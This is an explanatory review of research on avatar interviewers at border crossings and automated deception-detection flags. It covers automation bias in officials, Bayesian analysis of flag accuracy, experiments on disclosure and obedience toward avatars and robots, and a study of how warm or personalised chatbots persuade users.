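# Personalised avatar interviewers and automated recommendations: trust, deference and the accountability of officials

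## The avatar that questions, the person questioned and the official who decides

An avatar interviewer, also called an embodied conversational agent, is a computer-generated character with a face and a voice that asks a person questions and records the answers. Since about 2011, research teams working with border agencies in the United States and Europe have tried them out in permit offices and at crossings, usually with sensors meant to detect signs of deception. A human official keeps the legal power to admit, refuse or question the person further. Officers are short of time, and the main hope is that a machine could handle the routine questions and free them for cases that need a person. It is unclear how a face on a screen changes what people say and how they behave, and whether officials weigh the system's score or simply obey or ignore it.

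### One interview, from question to decision

At Nogales, Arizona, US border officers interview applicants for a trusted-traveller permit, which lets low-risk travellers cross faster. Each interview has about 20 standard questions, many of them yes-or-no. In tests in 2011 and 2012, a University of Arizona kiosk called AVATAR took over the questioning. *Field Tests of an AVATAR Interviewing System for Trusted Traveler Applicants*, by Nunamaker, Golob and colleagues, describes the procedure in enough detail to follow an imaginary applicant through it.

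Suppose the applicant took her husband's surname when she married. The character on the screen greets her and asks whether she has ever used any other names. She hesitates, unsure whether a maiden name counts, and then says yes. Observers at Nogales noted this confusion among people who had changed their names on marriage. The speech recognition picks out only "yes", "no" and "repeat", and the script branches according to the answer. Meanwhile the software measures features of her voice and compares them with her own baseline, so that a large departure from it stands out. It doesn't compare her with other people, so an applicant who is nervous throughout should not stand out.

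Each answer then appears on the officer's tablet with a colour: green for a normal reading, orange if one voice measure was anomalous, and red if more than one was. An orange or red answer is a flag, a signal that a person or an answer deserves suspicion or further checking. Our applicant's answer about names is orange. The officer looks through the answers, holds her own interview and chooses which questions to return to. She then decides whether to grant the permit.

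The kiosk is not designed to show that someone is lying, according to Aaron Elkins, one of its developers, in Scientific American's *Avatar Officer Installed at Arizona-Mexico Border Station*. An orange flag means that a voice measure changed, which a badly worded question might cause as easily as a lie. Nunamaker and colleagues did not test how often the flags fell on people who were lying.

The EU-funded project iBorderCtrl held the interview by webcam before the journey and scored the traveller's face instead of the voice. *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues, 2018) explains how the scoring works. For each second of video, the software encodes 38 features, such as whether the left eye is half closed, and a neural network turns them into a number between −1 (truthful) and +1 (deceptive). The score for an answer is the average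 over its seconds. With the initial settings, an average of +0.05 or more counts as deception, −0.05 or less as truth, and anything between as unknown, so answers scoring +0.06 and +0.9 are both classed as deceptive.

At the crossing, the traveller shows a QR code. The Intercept (2019) reported that the guard's tablet then displays a score out of 100. The number of answers scored as false determines whether the traveller counts as medium or high risk. According to project documents quoted by AlgorithmWatch, the guard retrieves this score in the same application used for the fingerprint, face and document checks. Keeley Crockett, one of the researchers, stressed in Defense One's *European Countries to Test AI Border Guards* (2018) that the output is a risk score and the decision is not fully automated.

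Both systems involve two relationships, which researchers have mostly studied separately. The first is between the person and the avatar, and it includes whether she believes the avatar, what she is willing to tell it, and whether its uniform or tone alters the voice and face that the sensors measure. The second is between the official and the recommendation. In *Trust in automation*, a review that much later work builds on, Lee and See (2004) argued that people respond to technology socially and that trust guides their reliance on machines they cannot fully understand. This fits both relationships, since the applicant cannot inspect the kiosk and the officer cannot recompute a voice score. But a finding about one need not hold for the other, because trust may lead an applicant to talk more freely and an officer to check less carefully.

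The two relationships merge when an official takes advice directly from a conversational agent, since the agent's warmth and tailoring then act on the official. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) tested this kind of advice and found that 38% to 44% of participants in each condition switched from approval to rejection after talking with the AI.

### Trust, reliance and how they go wrong

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. The Nogales officer trusts the tablet if she expects its colours to help her identify the applicants who need a longer interview. Reliance is her behaviour, such as going back to the question about names because it shows orange.

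Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, note that a person may think little of a system and still have to rely on it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, say that saving time and reducing workload are reason enough to rely on a system, and an officer with a full waiting room has both reasons. Stated trust may also be a poor guide to checking. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 chatbot users, most of them frequent users, and found a correlation of 0.01 between their stated trust in the answers and how much they said they double-checked them. The respondents were mostly young students answering a single question on each point, so the survey could have missed a weak link. Still, the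 result is reason enough not to treat an officer's answer to "do you trust the system?" as a measure of how she uses it.

Over-reliance means following a system's output when it is wrong, as when the officer concludes from the orange that our applicant is hiding an alias. Under-reliance means rejecting output that is right. Raees and Papangelis use "appropriate reliance" for the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. How often an officer agrees with the system doesn't measure this ability. If three flags in four were correct, an officer who accepted every one would be right three times in four without exercising any judgement.

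Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated recommendation more weight than the evidence warrants. It produces two kinds of error, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes both. Skitka, one of the psychologists who first studied the bias, defined them in *Automation*, a report to NASA. In an error of commission, a person follows an automated directive without checking other information, or despite it. For example, the officer records a suspected alias although the application on her desk lists the maiden name. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the aid failed to detect it. For example, the officer overlooks an address that does not match the one on another applicant's form because his answers are all marked green.

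One of Skitka's experiments shows how large these effects can be. She gave 80 undergraduates a simulated flying task with 100 events to respond to, and half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong directive on six others. Students knew that it was fallible and that their gauges were always right. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for those without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Yet they did better overall, with about 89 correct responses against 84, so the overall score alone would have hidden the new errors. They estimated the aid's reliability at about 81%, when it was in fact 94%, so overestimating the aid can hardly explain their errors.

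Researchers still dispute why people do this. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, contrast the explanation that people use the cue to save themselves the effort of looking with the explanation that they trust the machine too much. They also distinguish a weak form of the bias, in which a person never consults evidence that was easy to reach, from a strong form, in which the person sees contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. An officer shows the weak form if she never opens the application, and the strong form if she reads the maiden name there but still records an alias. The strong form calls for a different explanation from her.

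On their account, an error counts as automation bias only if contradicting evidence was available, and errors forced by an unreasonable workload may not count. This seems right, and it affects who should be blamed. When a guard has a score, a queue and no way to check the score, the fault for a wrong decision may lie with whoever designed the job.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, typically after seeing the algorithm fail. An officer who sees three false orange flags in a morning might stop opening the tablet, even though its flags would still have been more accurate than her guesses. The same officer can show both tendencies in the same week, so a finding of aversion in one setting does not refute a finding of automation bias in another.

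Personalisation means fitting an agent's language, appearance, manner or content to the person it deals with. The simplest example is a kiosk that offers the interview in Spanish. For a trial at Bucharest airport, the University of Arizona (2013) announced an interview tailored to the traveller's language, with visa questions specific to the country.

iBorderCtrl's designers planned something more ambitious. Their finished avatar was to change its attitude from one question to the next according to the deception score so far. In the experiment behind their accuracy figures, however, the avatar was a still picture of a man in uniform with a neutral expression. The difference is not cosmetic. If a doubtful second answer brings a changed manner at the third question, perhaps a sterner one, the traveller may tense up in response, and part of the next score will then be the system's own doing.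 Accuracy measured with a still picture cannot simply carry over to that interview.

### How far to follow a flag

An officer looking at an orange answer needs to know how likely it is that the applicant is lying. The detector's accuracy does not settle this by itself, because the answer also depends on how common lying is among the people she sees. Bayes' rule combines the two, most simply in terms of odds:

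odds of lying after a flag = odds of lying before it × (share of liars flagged ÷ share of truth-tellers flagged)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the flag as evidence. O'Shea and colleagues' detector correctly classified 73.66% of deceptive and 75.55% of truthful interviews. Taking both rates as roughly 75%, the detector flags 75% of liars and 25% of truth-tellers, so the ratio is three and a flag triples the odds that a traveller is lying.

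A flag triples the odds that a traveller is lying, but if one traveller in 1,000 lies, the odds rise only from 1:999 to 3:999. Among 100,000 travellers, the detector would flag 75 of the 100 liars and 24,975 of the 99,900 truthful travellers, so only 0.3% of the 25,050 people flagged would be lying. It would flag about a quarter of all travellers and still miss 25 liars.

Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019), in *The politics of deceptive borders*, made the calculation with iBorderCtrl's exact figures. They also found that 0.3% of flags would be right if one traveller in 1,000 lies, and about 14% if 5% lie. About one traveller in four would have to lie before a flag was as likely to be right as wrong. The paper cites a 2003 review by the US National Research Council, which judged the polygraph unsuitable for screening where the guilty are rare, even if it performed as its vendors claimed.

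A flag is much more likely to be right where lying is common. If one person in five is lying, a flag raises the odds of lying from 1:4 to 3:4, so about 43% of flagged people are lying. In O'Shea and colleagues' laboratory, 17 of the 32 participants were playing liars, and at even odds a flag from a 75% accurate detector is right 75% of the time. This is probably why "75% accurate" sounds as though three in four flagged travellers are lying, which is roughly true in the laboratory but far from true at a border.

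The 75% accuracy figure is itself unreliable. It is the average of nine test runs, each on one truthful and one deceptive participant whose interviews were not used to train the network, and accuracy for single individuals ranged from 10% to 100%. The researchers also reported about 96% accuracy, but that network was trained on other moments from the same people's interviews. Even at 96% accuracy, if one traveller in 1,000 were lying, only 2.3% of those flagged would be liars. For half of flagged travellers to be lying at that rate, a detector that catches 75% of liars could wrongly flag no more than about one truthful traveller in 1,330, whereas this one wrongly flags one in four.

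An official should act on a flag when the odds that the traveller is lying exceed the harm of acting against a truthful person divided by the benefit of acting against a liar. In the one-in-1,000 case the odds after a flag are 1 to 333, so an extra round of questions is worthwhile only if the benefit of catching one liar outweighs the harm of 333 needless rounds. Of the scenarios in O'Shea and colleagues' experiment, that may well be true of a pathogen in a suitcase but could hardly be true of a packet of forbidden seeds. Refusing entry on the flag alone would mean turning away 333 truthful travellers for every liar, and I doubt that any agency would defend that openly.

 

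Officials rarely know how common lying is among the people being questioned. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik note that iBorderCtrl's public documents do not make clear how common the project expected lying to be. Without an estimate of that rate, a border guard cannot work out from a score how likely it is that a traveller is lying.

The usual reply is that a human checks the flag. Suppose the official is also right 75% of the time and her mistakes are independent of the machine's. When she agrees with a flag, the odds that the person is lying triple again, to 9 to 999. Liars then make up about 0.9% of the people both suspect, compared with 0.3% of those the machine flags. She also clears about 19 of the 75 liars the machine flagged.

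| Share of travellers lying | Lying, among those flagged | Lying, among those flagged and independently suspected by an equally accurate official |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 20 | 13.6% | 32.1% |
| 1 in 5 | 42.9% | 69.2% |
| 1 in 2 | 75% | 90% |

An official who copies the flag adds no information. Her "yes" is as likely for a flagged truth-teller as for a flagged liar, so the likelihood ratio is one and the figures in the middle column do not change. The legal duty of human oversight requires that a person be able to understand, check and overrule an automated system, but it achieves little in such a case, even though the file would contain two judgements.

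Adding a second person does not necessarily add an independent judgement. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone and found them equally likely to miss what the automation missed and to follow it when it was wrong. At Nogales the officer could see the colours before she asked her own questions, which makes it difficult to form an independent impression. The 75% figure is also generous for a person who judges by demeanour. The reviews that Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik cite put lie detection from non-verbal behaviour close to chance, which would bring the likelihood ratio back to about one. An official adds most when she uses something the sensors never measured, which in our applicant's case is the line on the form with her maiden name.

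### What each kind of evidence can show

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of a face, a tone or a wrong recommendation, and the experimenter knows who lied, but participants often have little at stake. In the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), the four studies that found no automation bias had all used domain experts on tasks that fitted their work. Field trials show whether officers and travellers can and do use a system under working conditions, but seldom who was lying. Observational records cover far more decisions but mostly omit the reasons for them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) makes this point about chatbot transcripts, which preserve what users say next but little of what they believe or later decide. Law and case reports establish who had a duty and who had to answer for a decision.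 They cannot be used to measure how often things go wrong, because cases mostly reach a court or an inquiry only after something has gone wrong.

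## Experiments on being questioned by an avatar

The experiments in this section studied people being questioned by an avatar, and none asked officials to weigh an automated recommendation. Some measured what people thought of the avatar. Others measured how much people told it, how their bodies reacted or whether they did as it asked. A result on one of these outcomes is weak evidence about the others, since people may rate an avatar as trustworthy and still lie to it.

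### Two accounts of why a face has social effects

In *It doesn't matter what you are!*, von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2010) tested two competing theories of why people treat a character on a screen as if it were a person.

The first comes from the communication researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues, who held that people apply social rules to computers automatically because the human brain developed when only people spoke and took turns. On this account, speech, turn-taking or a familiar role such as interviewer is enough to trigger social habits, whatever people know about the machine. In one of Nass's experiments, people rated a computer's performance more kindly when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, much as they might spare the feelings of a colleague who asked directly. Participants in these studies denied reacting socially to computers.

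The psychologist Jim Blascovich gave a much larger role to people's belief that a human controls the character. In his threshold model, a character influences people socially only once they feel that they are really communicating with someone. Belief in a human controller and realistic behaviour both contribute to that feeling, and more of one can make up for less of the other. Even a crude character can therefore influence people who think a human controls it, but a character they take for a program has to behave very realistically.

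According to Nass, travellers who know that a border kiosk is automatic would still behave much as they would with an officer, because it speaks and asks the questions an officer asks. But according to Blascovich, they would react weakly unless the character is very lifelike.

Von der Pütten and colleagues' review found that earlier evidence was mixed. In one experiment, all participants heard the same recorded computer voice. Those who believed a human was interviewing them smiled more and filled more of the silences than those who believed it was a computer, but the two groups rated the interviewer the same and reported the same feelings. In the team's own 2010 experiment, participants talked about themselves to a virtual listener. The researchers told some that a human controlled it and others that it was a program, and varied whether it gave signs of listening. Signs of listening affected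 what participants thought of the listener and how they behaved, while believing that a human controlled it made hardly any difference to either.

This favours Nass's account, or at least a revised version in which more human-like cues produce stronger reactions. Blascovich's model also gives realism a role, but it predicts that believing a person controls the character should matter a good deal when the character behaves unrealistically. However, the participants had nothing to hide, and people who are lying may care more about who is listening than people who are telling a story.

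### An interviewer chosen to look powerful

The developers of the Arizona kiosk assumed that the agent's appearance would affect people and meant to use that effect. Derrick and Nunamaker, in *Avatar-based Kiosk with Interpersonal Sensors*, list appearance and demeanour alongside influence tactics and impression management as ways for the agent to affect the person it interviews. Nunamaker, Derrick and colleagues (2011) then reported three studies behind the design in *Embodied Conversational Agent-Based Kiosk for Automated Interviewing*. A patent application by Nunamaker, Burgoon and colleagues (2013), under almost the same title, describes the procedures in detail.

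In the first study, 88 people packed a bag and took it to a mock checkpoint, where an avatar asked them 16 questions. The avatar was male or female and either smiled or had a neutral expression. The designers kept other features, including skin colour, blinking and head movements, as similar as they could. The avatar changed after every four questions, so each participant met all four versions, in random order. After each set of four questions, participants rated the version they had just met on seven-point scales between opposites such as "weak" and "powerful".

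The table shows which version participants rated higher. The percentages, calculated here from the published test statistics, show how much of the variation in ratings each difference accounts for, after adjusting for each person's general tendency to rate high or low.

| Rating | Man or woman | Neutral or smiling |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Man (38%) | Neutral (6%) |
| Trustworthiness | Man (4%) | No clear difference |
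| Expertise | Man (5%) | No clear difference |
| Likeability | Woman (26%) | Smiling (30%) |

Appearance clearly affected how powerful and likeable the avatar seemed, but it had much less effect on trustworthiness and expertise. The male avatar was rated more trustworthy than the female one, but the difference is significant only on a one-tailed test, which assumes in advance that the female avatar could not be rated higher. Smiling made the avatar more likeable but not more trustworthy, so a friendly face may not be an easy way to win a traveller's trust.

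Participants rated the avatar as most powerful after the first set of questions, in which it told them that it was detecting deception in their answers. The accusation may have caused this, but so could the novelty of the situation, because the questions always came in the same order.

All of these results are ratings, so they do not show whether participants answered the powerful man more honestly or told the likeable woman more. The study also used only one male and one female character, each with its own voice actor, so some of the apparent effect of gender may come from those particular faces and voices.

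In the second study, a professional examiner instead of an avatar questioned participants while a hidden teleprompter told them when to lie. The team analysed the voices of 81 participants. In the fitted equation, lying changed vocal pitch by −18 hertz plus 1.4 hertz for every decibel of voice quality, a measure of how clear the voice is. The equation therefore predicts that lying lowers the pitch of a rough voice and raises the pitch of one clearer than about 13 decibels, so a kiosk could not treat a high voice as a simple sign of lying.

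The third study combined the avatar with the voice sensor. Twenty-nine experienced border guards from 14 European countries packed a bag for a mock airport screening. Sixteen first built a realistic but harmless bomb and packed it with their clothes. All 29 were told to convince the avatar that they were credible. The team used only the neutral male avatar, because participants in the first study had found him the most dominant. The analysis focused on whether anyone had given the guard a prohibited item to carry. Only the bomb makers had to lie when answering that question.

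The bomb makers' voices were no higher on average than the others', but their pitch varied 25% more. If building the bomb had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about four times in a hundred (p = 0.04). This is weak evidence, because the team tested two measures of pitch and the result would not be significant after the usual correction for two tests.

The guards' average pitch was also oddly high, at 338 hertz, even though 22 of the 29 guards were men. In the second study, the average was 129 hertz for men and 201 for women. Nunamaker and colleagues attribute the guards' high pitch to nerves, and the guards did say they felt nervous in front of the avatar. A measurement error would explain so high a figure at least as well.

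If nerves were the cause, the dominant avatar may have been counterproductive. The researchers suggest that it made everyone so tense that the liars hardly stood out. No guard met a smiling avatar or a human interviewer, so the study cannot show whether a gentler interviewer would have worked better.

### Believing that a human is in control

*Interviewing Suspects with Avatars* (Ströfer, Ufkes and colleagues, 2016) starts from a doubt about automated lie detection. Sensors measure signs of stress, which liars feel partly because they fear the other person will see through the lie. Someone who thinks that only a program is listening may feel little of that fear.

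The team led participants into a small fraud to give them something to lie about. The 107 students thought they were trying out a test of management skills, with €50 for each of the three best performers. They stood in for an employee on sick leave and came across an urgent contract that carried the employee's name and needed a signature, and 88% signed it. The experimenter then told them that they had not been allowed to sign and that a virtual agent would interview them about it. A letter advised each student either to tell the truth throughout, to lie throughout, or to lie only about the signature.

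A male avatar called Brad then asked the students ten questions, and the eighth was whether the signature was theirs. Sensors on two fingers recorded skin conductance, which rises with arousal. A hidden assistant chose Brad's questions and replies, but the students did not know whether Brad acted on his own. The researchers measured what the students believed about this, rather than assigning the belief, by asking them afterwards to rate how far they thought a human or a computer had been in control.

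Among the 79 students with usable data, skin conductance rose by an average of 2.29 microsiemens in those who lied throughout and 1.47 in those who told the truth. Liars were clearly more aroused than truth-tellers among students who leaned towards believing that a human operated Brad, but there was no detectable difference among those who leaned towards a computer. Students who lied only about the signature showed a similar but weaker pattern, which could be due to chance (p = 0.09). This weakens the case for practical use, because liars outside the laboratory mostly tell the truth and lie only about the point that matters.

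Truth-tellers were more aroused the more they thought a computer was in control. This is firmer evidence about why the gap closed than the apparent fall in liars' arousal in front of a machine, which was not statistically reliable. Ströfer and colleagues suggest that the truth-tellers had a good excuse for signing and expected a human, but not a program, to understand it. The Nogales applicant with the maiden name is in much the same position, because the kiosk cannot take her innocent explanation into account.

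The results appear to support Blascovich, since the same avatar had different effects depending on who people thought was behind it. But the students formed these beliefs themselves and reported them after the interview, so a student who had felt tense while lying might have concluded that a person must have been watching. The researchers recommend assigning the belief in future experiments. They also suggest telling interviewees that a human controls the avatar, but if the kiosk is automatic, this would deceive every traveller who uses it.

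### Taking the face away

*Look into my eyes* (Hsu, Gross and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments on eyewitness memory that show how much can depend on assigning the belief. In the first, 105 adults watched a five-minute film about a lost child. A day or six weeks later, they described it either to a woman or to an avatar built to look like her, which she voiced from another room.

Interviewees gave about 54 correct details to the avatar and 52 to the woman, with about five errors in each case. Earlier studies had found some gains in accuracy with avatars, but on open questions for children and on specific questions for adults. Hsu and colleagues found neither gain. Their equivalence test could rule out only differences larger than about two-thirds of a standard deviation, so either interviewer may still have a modest advantage.

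Hsu and colleagues also asked the 53 people who had met the avatar who they thought was operating it. The 14 who thought it was a computer gave more accurate accounts than the rest (93.6% compared with 89.9%). In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person was working the avatar like a puppet and others that it ran on artificial intelligence. Accuracy was 90.2% and 89.7% respectively, so the apparent effect of belief had gone. The researchers think the first result may have been a false positive.

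Ströfer and colleagues also measured participants' belief rather than assigning it, so their finding could fail in the same way. The question is still open, because Hsu and colleagues did not measure whether participants felt watched, and remembering a film is much less threatening than lying about a fraud. Still, two experiments that assigned the belief found that it had little effect, and their results should count for more than the correlation in Ströfer and colleagues' data.

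The second experiment also compared the human-like avatar with a moving sound wave, with the same hidden woman speaking in both cases. Of the 109 participants, those who saw only the wave reported 16% more correct details (26.7 against 22.9) and 32% more wrong ones (3.2 against 2.4), so accuracy was about 90% in both groups. This was probably because they were more willing to mention things they were unsure of, rather than because they remembered the film better. That willingness might help a detective looking for leads, but at a border an extra wrong detail could look like a lie.

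The face seems to matter in a similar way when the information is personal and sensitive. Pickard and Roster (2020) compared a recorded voice, an avatar and a human interviewer. People disclosed more to the voice than to the avatar or the human, and there was no significant difference between those two. Von der Pütten and colleagues describe older experiments in which people choosing what to watch were more likely to pick a documentary about Einstein over a James Bond film when a human-like character asked them than when the question came as text or as a voice. A face seems to make people want to look good, which may explain why they disclose less to one. This fits Nass's account better than Blascovich's, since nobody had to believe that the character was a person.

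An agency that wanted travellers to speak more freely could therefore try leaving the face out, which would be cheaper than personalising it. Personalisation could mean giving the avatar a face like the traveller's own, but the evidence on resemblance is mostly about how closely people's own avatars look like them. In *Avatar-driven self-disclosure* (2014), Hooi and Cho surveyed 209 users of the online world Second Life. Resemblance was associated with greater self-awareness and a stronger sense of presence in the virtual world, which were linked to more disclosure, and with feeling identifiable, which was linked to less. A survey cannot establish that resemblance caused either effect. A border interview also differs from Second Life because the avatar represents the interviewer, and the traveller, having just handed over a passport, has no anonymity left to protect.

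### Does an avatar have authority?

Border interviews rely on people following instructions as well as disclosing information. The interviewer's authority may matter more than its charm in getting people to comply.

A uniform can make people much more willing to obey the person wearing it. Police1 describes an experiment by the psychologist Leonard Bickman in which an assistant stopped pedestrians and ordered them to pick up a paper bag, give someone a dime or step back from a bus stop. Cooperation was high only when the assistant wore a police-style uniform, rather than a milkman's uniform or ordinary clothes. Most people kept obeying the uniformed assistant after he had walked away. Because Bickman's assistant was a person, the experiment can only suggest how the uniform on iBorderCtrl's avatar, or the shirt and tie at Nogales, might affect people. None of the avatar experiments in this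 section varied clothing.

In *Would you Follow my Instructions if I was not Human?*, Schneeberger, Ehrhardt and colleagues (2019) tested obedience to a virtual agent. Sixty women thought they were helping to evaluate a creativity test. Over a video link, either a female avatar or a woman gave them up to 18 increasingly embarrassing instructions. The instructions began with rhymes for "tree" and went on to imitating a monkey, throwing a coffee cup on the floor and saying something really insulting. The last was to pocket a pen discreetly on the way out.

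Participants obeyed the avatar as much as they obeyed the woman, and about 45% carried out all 18 instructions. They also felt as much stress and shame with the avatar as with the woman. Both instructors appeared on a screen, so physical presence cannot have affected the comparison. But each group had only 30 women, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Most participants were also first-year psychology students earning course credit, and they may have obeyed more because of the university's authority than because of the face on the screen.

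Experiments with robots have a similar problem. Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, ran a milder version of Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an authority tells participants to give another person what they believe are electric shocks. A robot gave the orders to 20 participants and a professor gave them to another 20. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that 18 people in each group pressed all ten shock buttons. With groups this small, the true rates of obedience to the robot and the professor could still differ by some 20 percentage points.

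Robots did worse than humans when the work was long and dull. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, Derek Cormier and colleagues at the University of Manitoba had people rename computer files in ever larger batches while an experimenter pressed them to continue. With a human experimenter, 86% of participants continued for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46% with a robot. According to Vice, however, the human wore a lab coat and the robot was knee-high with a high-pitched voice, so the two also differed in dress, size and voice. In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021) found that civilians kept going at another tedious task for an average of 21.5 minutes with a human coach and less than 10 with a robot. In an experiment at SWPS University in Poland, 63% of participants obeyed a robot and 75% obeyed a human, and people worked more slowly under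 the robot.

The length of the task may explain part of the disagreement. An embarrassing order takes seconds to carry out and some nerve to refuse, whereas anyone can drift away from a dull job once the supervisor seems unlikely to mind. A kiosk interview lasts a few minutes, so it is closer to the experiments in which machines did as well as people. The comparison is only suggestive, because a robot in the room differs from a face on a screen.

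Fewer studies have examined voice and role. Schreuter had an assistant try to sway people's answers in a general knowledge quiz, and people changed their answers more often when it had a human voice than when it used text. Sternness may backfire. When Saunderson and Nejat (2021) gave a small robot control over rewards and penalties, it persuaded people less than when it acted as their equal. This is consistent with the finding on nervous border guards, though the experimenters did not vary sternness itself in either case.

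The avatar or robot had no legal power in any of these experiments. At a real border crossing, travellers know that an officer can refuse them entry, so most would presumably answer the kiosk even if they did not respect its avatar. An authoritative manner would therefore do little to increase compliance, but it may still make honest people tense.

### Telling a machine more and reacting to it less

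Some experiments suggest that people are franker with a machine than with a person, and Ströfer and colleagues' results suggest that lying to a machine produces a weaker physical response. Greater frankness would help a border agency, but a weaker response would make lies harder to detect from physical signs. Both effects could arise because people who do not feel judged have less reason to hide embarrassing facts or to worry about how a lie is received.

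The best-known experiment on frankness is by Lucas and colleagues (2014), who had a virtual human conduct clinical screening interviews. According to Ströfer and colleagues, participants who thought a human was in control disclosed less and tried harder to make a good impression. Here the researchers assigned the belief, so this is stronger evidence for Blascovich's side than the skin-conductance data. The result conflicts with the null results of von der Pütten and colleagues and of Hsu and colleagues, perhaps because a person discussing their mental health has more to be embarrassed about than someone recalling a film.

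A patient also gains from being frank, because a clinician can help only with problems the patient mentions, whereas a smuggler gains nothing. The disclosure experiments therefore give some reason to expect that honest travellers would tell a kiosk more than they would tell an officer, but hardly any reason to expect smugglers to confess. If the skin-conductance finding also holds, an agency that replaced an officer with an openly automatic kiosk would get fuller answers from honest travellers and weaker signals from dishonest ones.

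People react to automated interviewers to some extent. In *Embodied Conversational Agent-Based Deception Detection* (2016), Elkins, Proudfoot and colleagues had an agent interview people, some of whom had committed a mock crime, and skin conductance measurements confirmed that the interviews aroused them. But arousal helps detect deception only if the guilty show more of it than the innocent, and Ströfer and colleagues found that this difference disappeared when people thought they were talking to a computer.

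A detector might avoid the problem by testing for recognition instead of stress. Nunamaker and colleagues' patent application describes a test in which 30 border guards and 11 students saw a picture of a mock bomb with its switch removed. People who had earlier built the bomb spent 29% of the time looking at the area where the switch should have been, compared with 13% for the others. A rule based on gaze and pupil size classified 36 of the 41 correctly, though the researchers apparently chose its cut-offs using data from the same people. Noticing a missing switch depends on memory, so feeling judged should affect the result less. However, the interviewer must already have a picture of something the guilty would recognise, and border officers seldom do.

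The avatars in most of these experiments followed a script or had a hidden person choosing their words. Researchers have begun to study interviewers that run on language models. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) examines behaviour, breakdowns and trust in interviews led by a multimodal model. Two older results look especially likely to change with such systems. The truth-tellers in Ströfer and colleagues' study may have been uneasy because they thought a computer could not understand an excuse, but a language model can ask about a maiden name and make sense of the reply. Blascovich's model also predicts that a machine will have the same social influence as a person once people can no longer tell from the conversation whether a human is answering. Interviewees might then hold back as much as they do with an officer, and lying might again produce a detectable skin response.

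## Experiments on advice from warm and personalised conversational systems

Participants in the experiments in this section made decisions with advice from a conversational system. Most were members of the public rather than officials.

Researchers use "personalisation" for at least four changes to an adviser. Tailored content fits the message to the user's background, for example by explaining a flood barrier to a nurse in terms of triage. A warm tone adds friendliness, but often in the same way for everyone, which makes it barely personal. Resemblance gives the adviser the user's own face, voice or way of speaking. Shared values or opinions mean that the adviser argues from what the user already believes. An agency could adopt any of these without the others, and their effects seem to differ.

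### The same arguments delivered in four ways

In *Personalized to Persuade*, 407 adults in the UK considered a plan for flood barriers in a fictional city. Experts recommended a budget that would cover the project's risks but leave less money for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then asked a chatbot questions and gave their decision and rating again.

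The chatbot gave everyone the same prepared arguments that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and the researchers varied only the delivery. The warm version praised the participant's questions and used emojis. The contextualised version mentioned the participant's job, studies or hobbies and drew analogies from them. Each cue could be present or absent, which made four versions, and about 100 people used each one. The trust ratings in the table are on a scale from 1 to 7.

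| Version of the chatbot | Fall in confidence in the experts (points) | Emotional trust | Competent trust | First approvers who switched to rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, no background | 11.5 | 4.60 | 5.09 | 60% |
| Neutral, with background | 4.4 | 4.44 | 4.80 | 54% |
| Warm, no background | 4.0 | 4.56 | 4.87 | 58% |
| Warm, with background | 8.2 | 4.47 | 4.79 | 56% |

The plain chatbot lowered confidence in the experts the most. Adding either warmth or background references made it less persuasive, but adding both left it about as persuasive as the plain version. The researchers suggest that personal references may seem natural from a friendly speaker but out of place from a neutral one, though they did not test this. They also suggest that the analogies diluted the arguments, since answers with background references were about 21 words longer and the added words were not about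 the budget. Dilution cannot be the whole explanation, because background references lengthened the warm chatbot's answers by just as much without making them less persuasive.

Decisions hardly differed between versions, with 38% to 44% of all participants moving from approving the budget to rejecting it. Among those who first approved it, 57% switched, whereas only 9.5% of those who first rejected it moved the other way. This imbalance suggests that the arguments changed people's minds, since people who were merely wavering would have moved in both directions. However, only about 70 people per version had first approved the budget, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points between versions.

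The experiment also cannot show that people deferred to the chatbot because it was an AI. No group heard or read the same counterarguments from a person, and a human critic who spoke last might have persuaded as many people to switch. The budget question also had no right answer, so the switching shows reliance but not necessarily over-reliance.

Participants rated two kinds of trust. Emotional trust meant feeling secure, comfortable and content about relying on the assistant. "Competent trust" meant believing it was honest, unbiased and of integrity, which is closer to good faith than to skill. Neither cue detectably changed either kind. Once the researchers had accounted for the first decision, only competent trust predicted rejecting the budget (p = 0.04). The estimate for emotional trust was about half as large and could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that only competent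 trust matters. Participants rated their trust after deciding, and some may have rated the assistant more highly because they had just agreed with it.

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, had 115 people talk to chatbots that varied in warmth, competence and empathy, and found that warmth predicted how much people trusted them. Participants held more than 2,000 conversations in all, so they had plenty of opportunity to compare chatbots. In the flood-barrier experiment, each person talked to only one chatbot, and participants rated even the neutral version above the midpoint for warmth, so extra friendliness may have added little.

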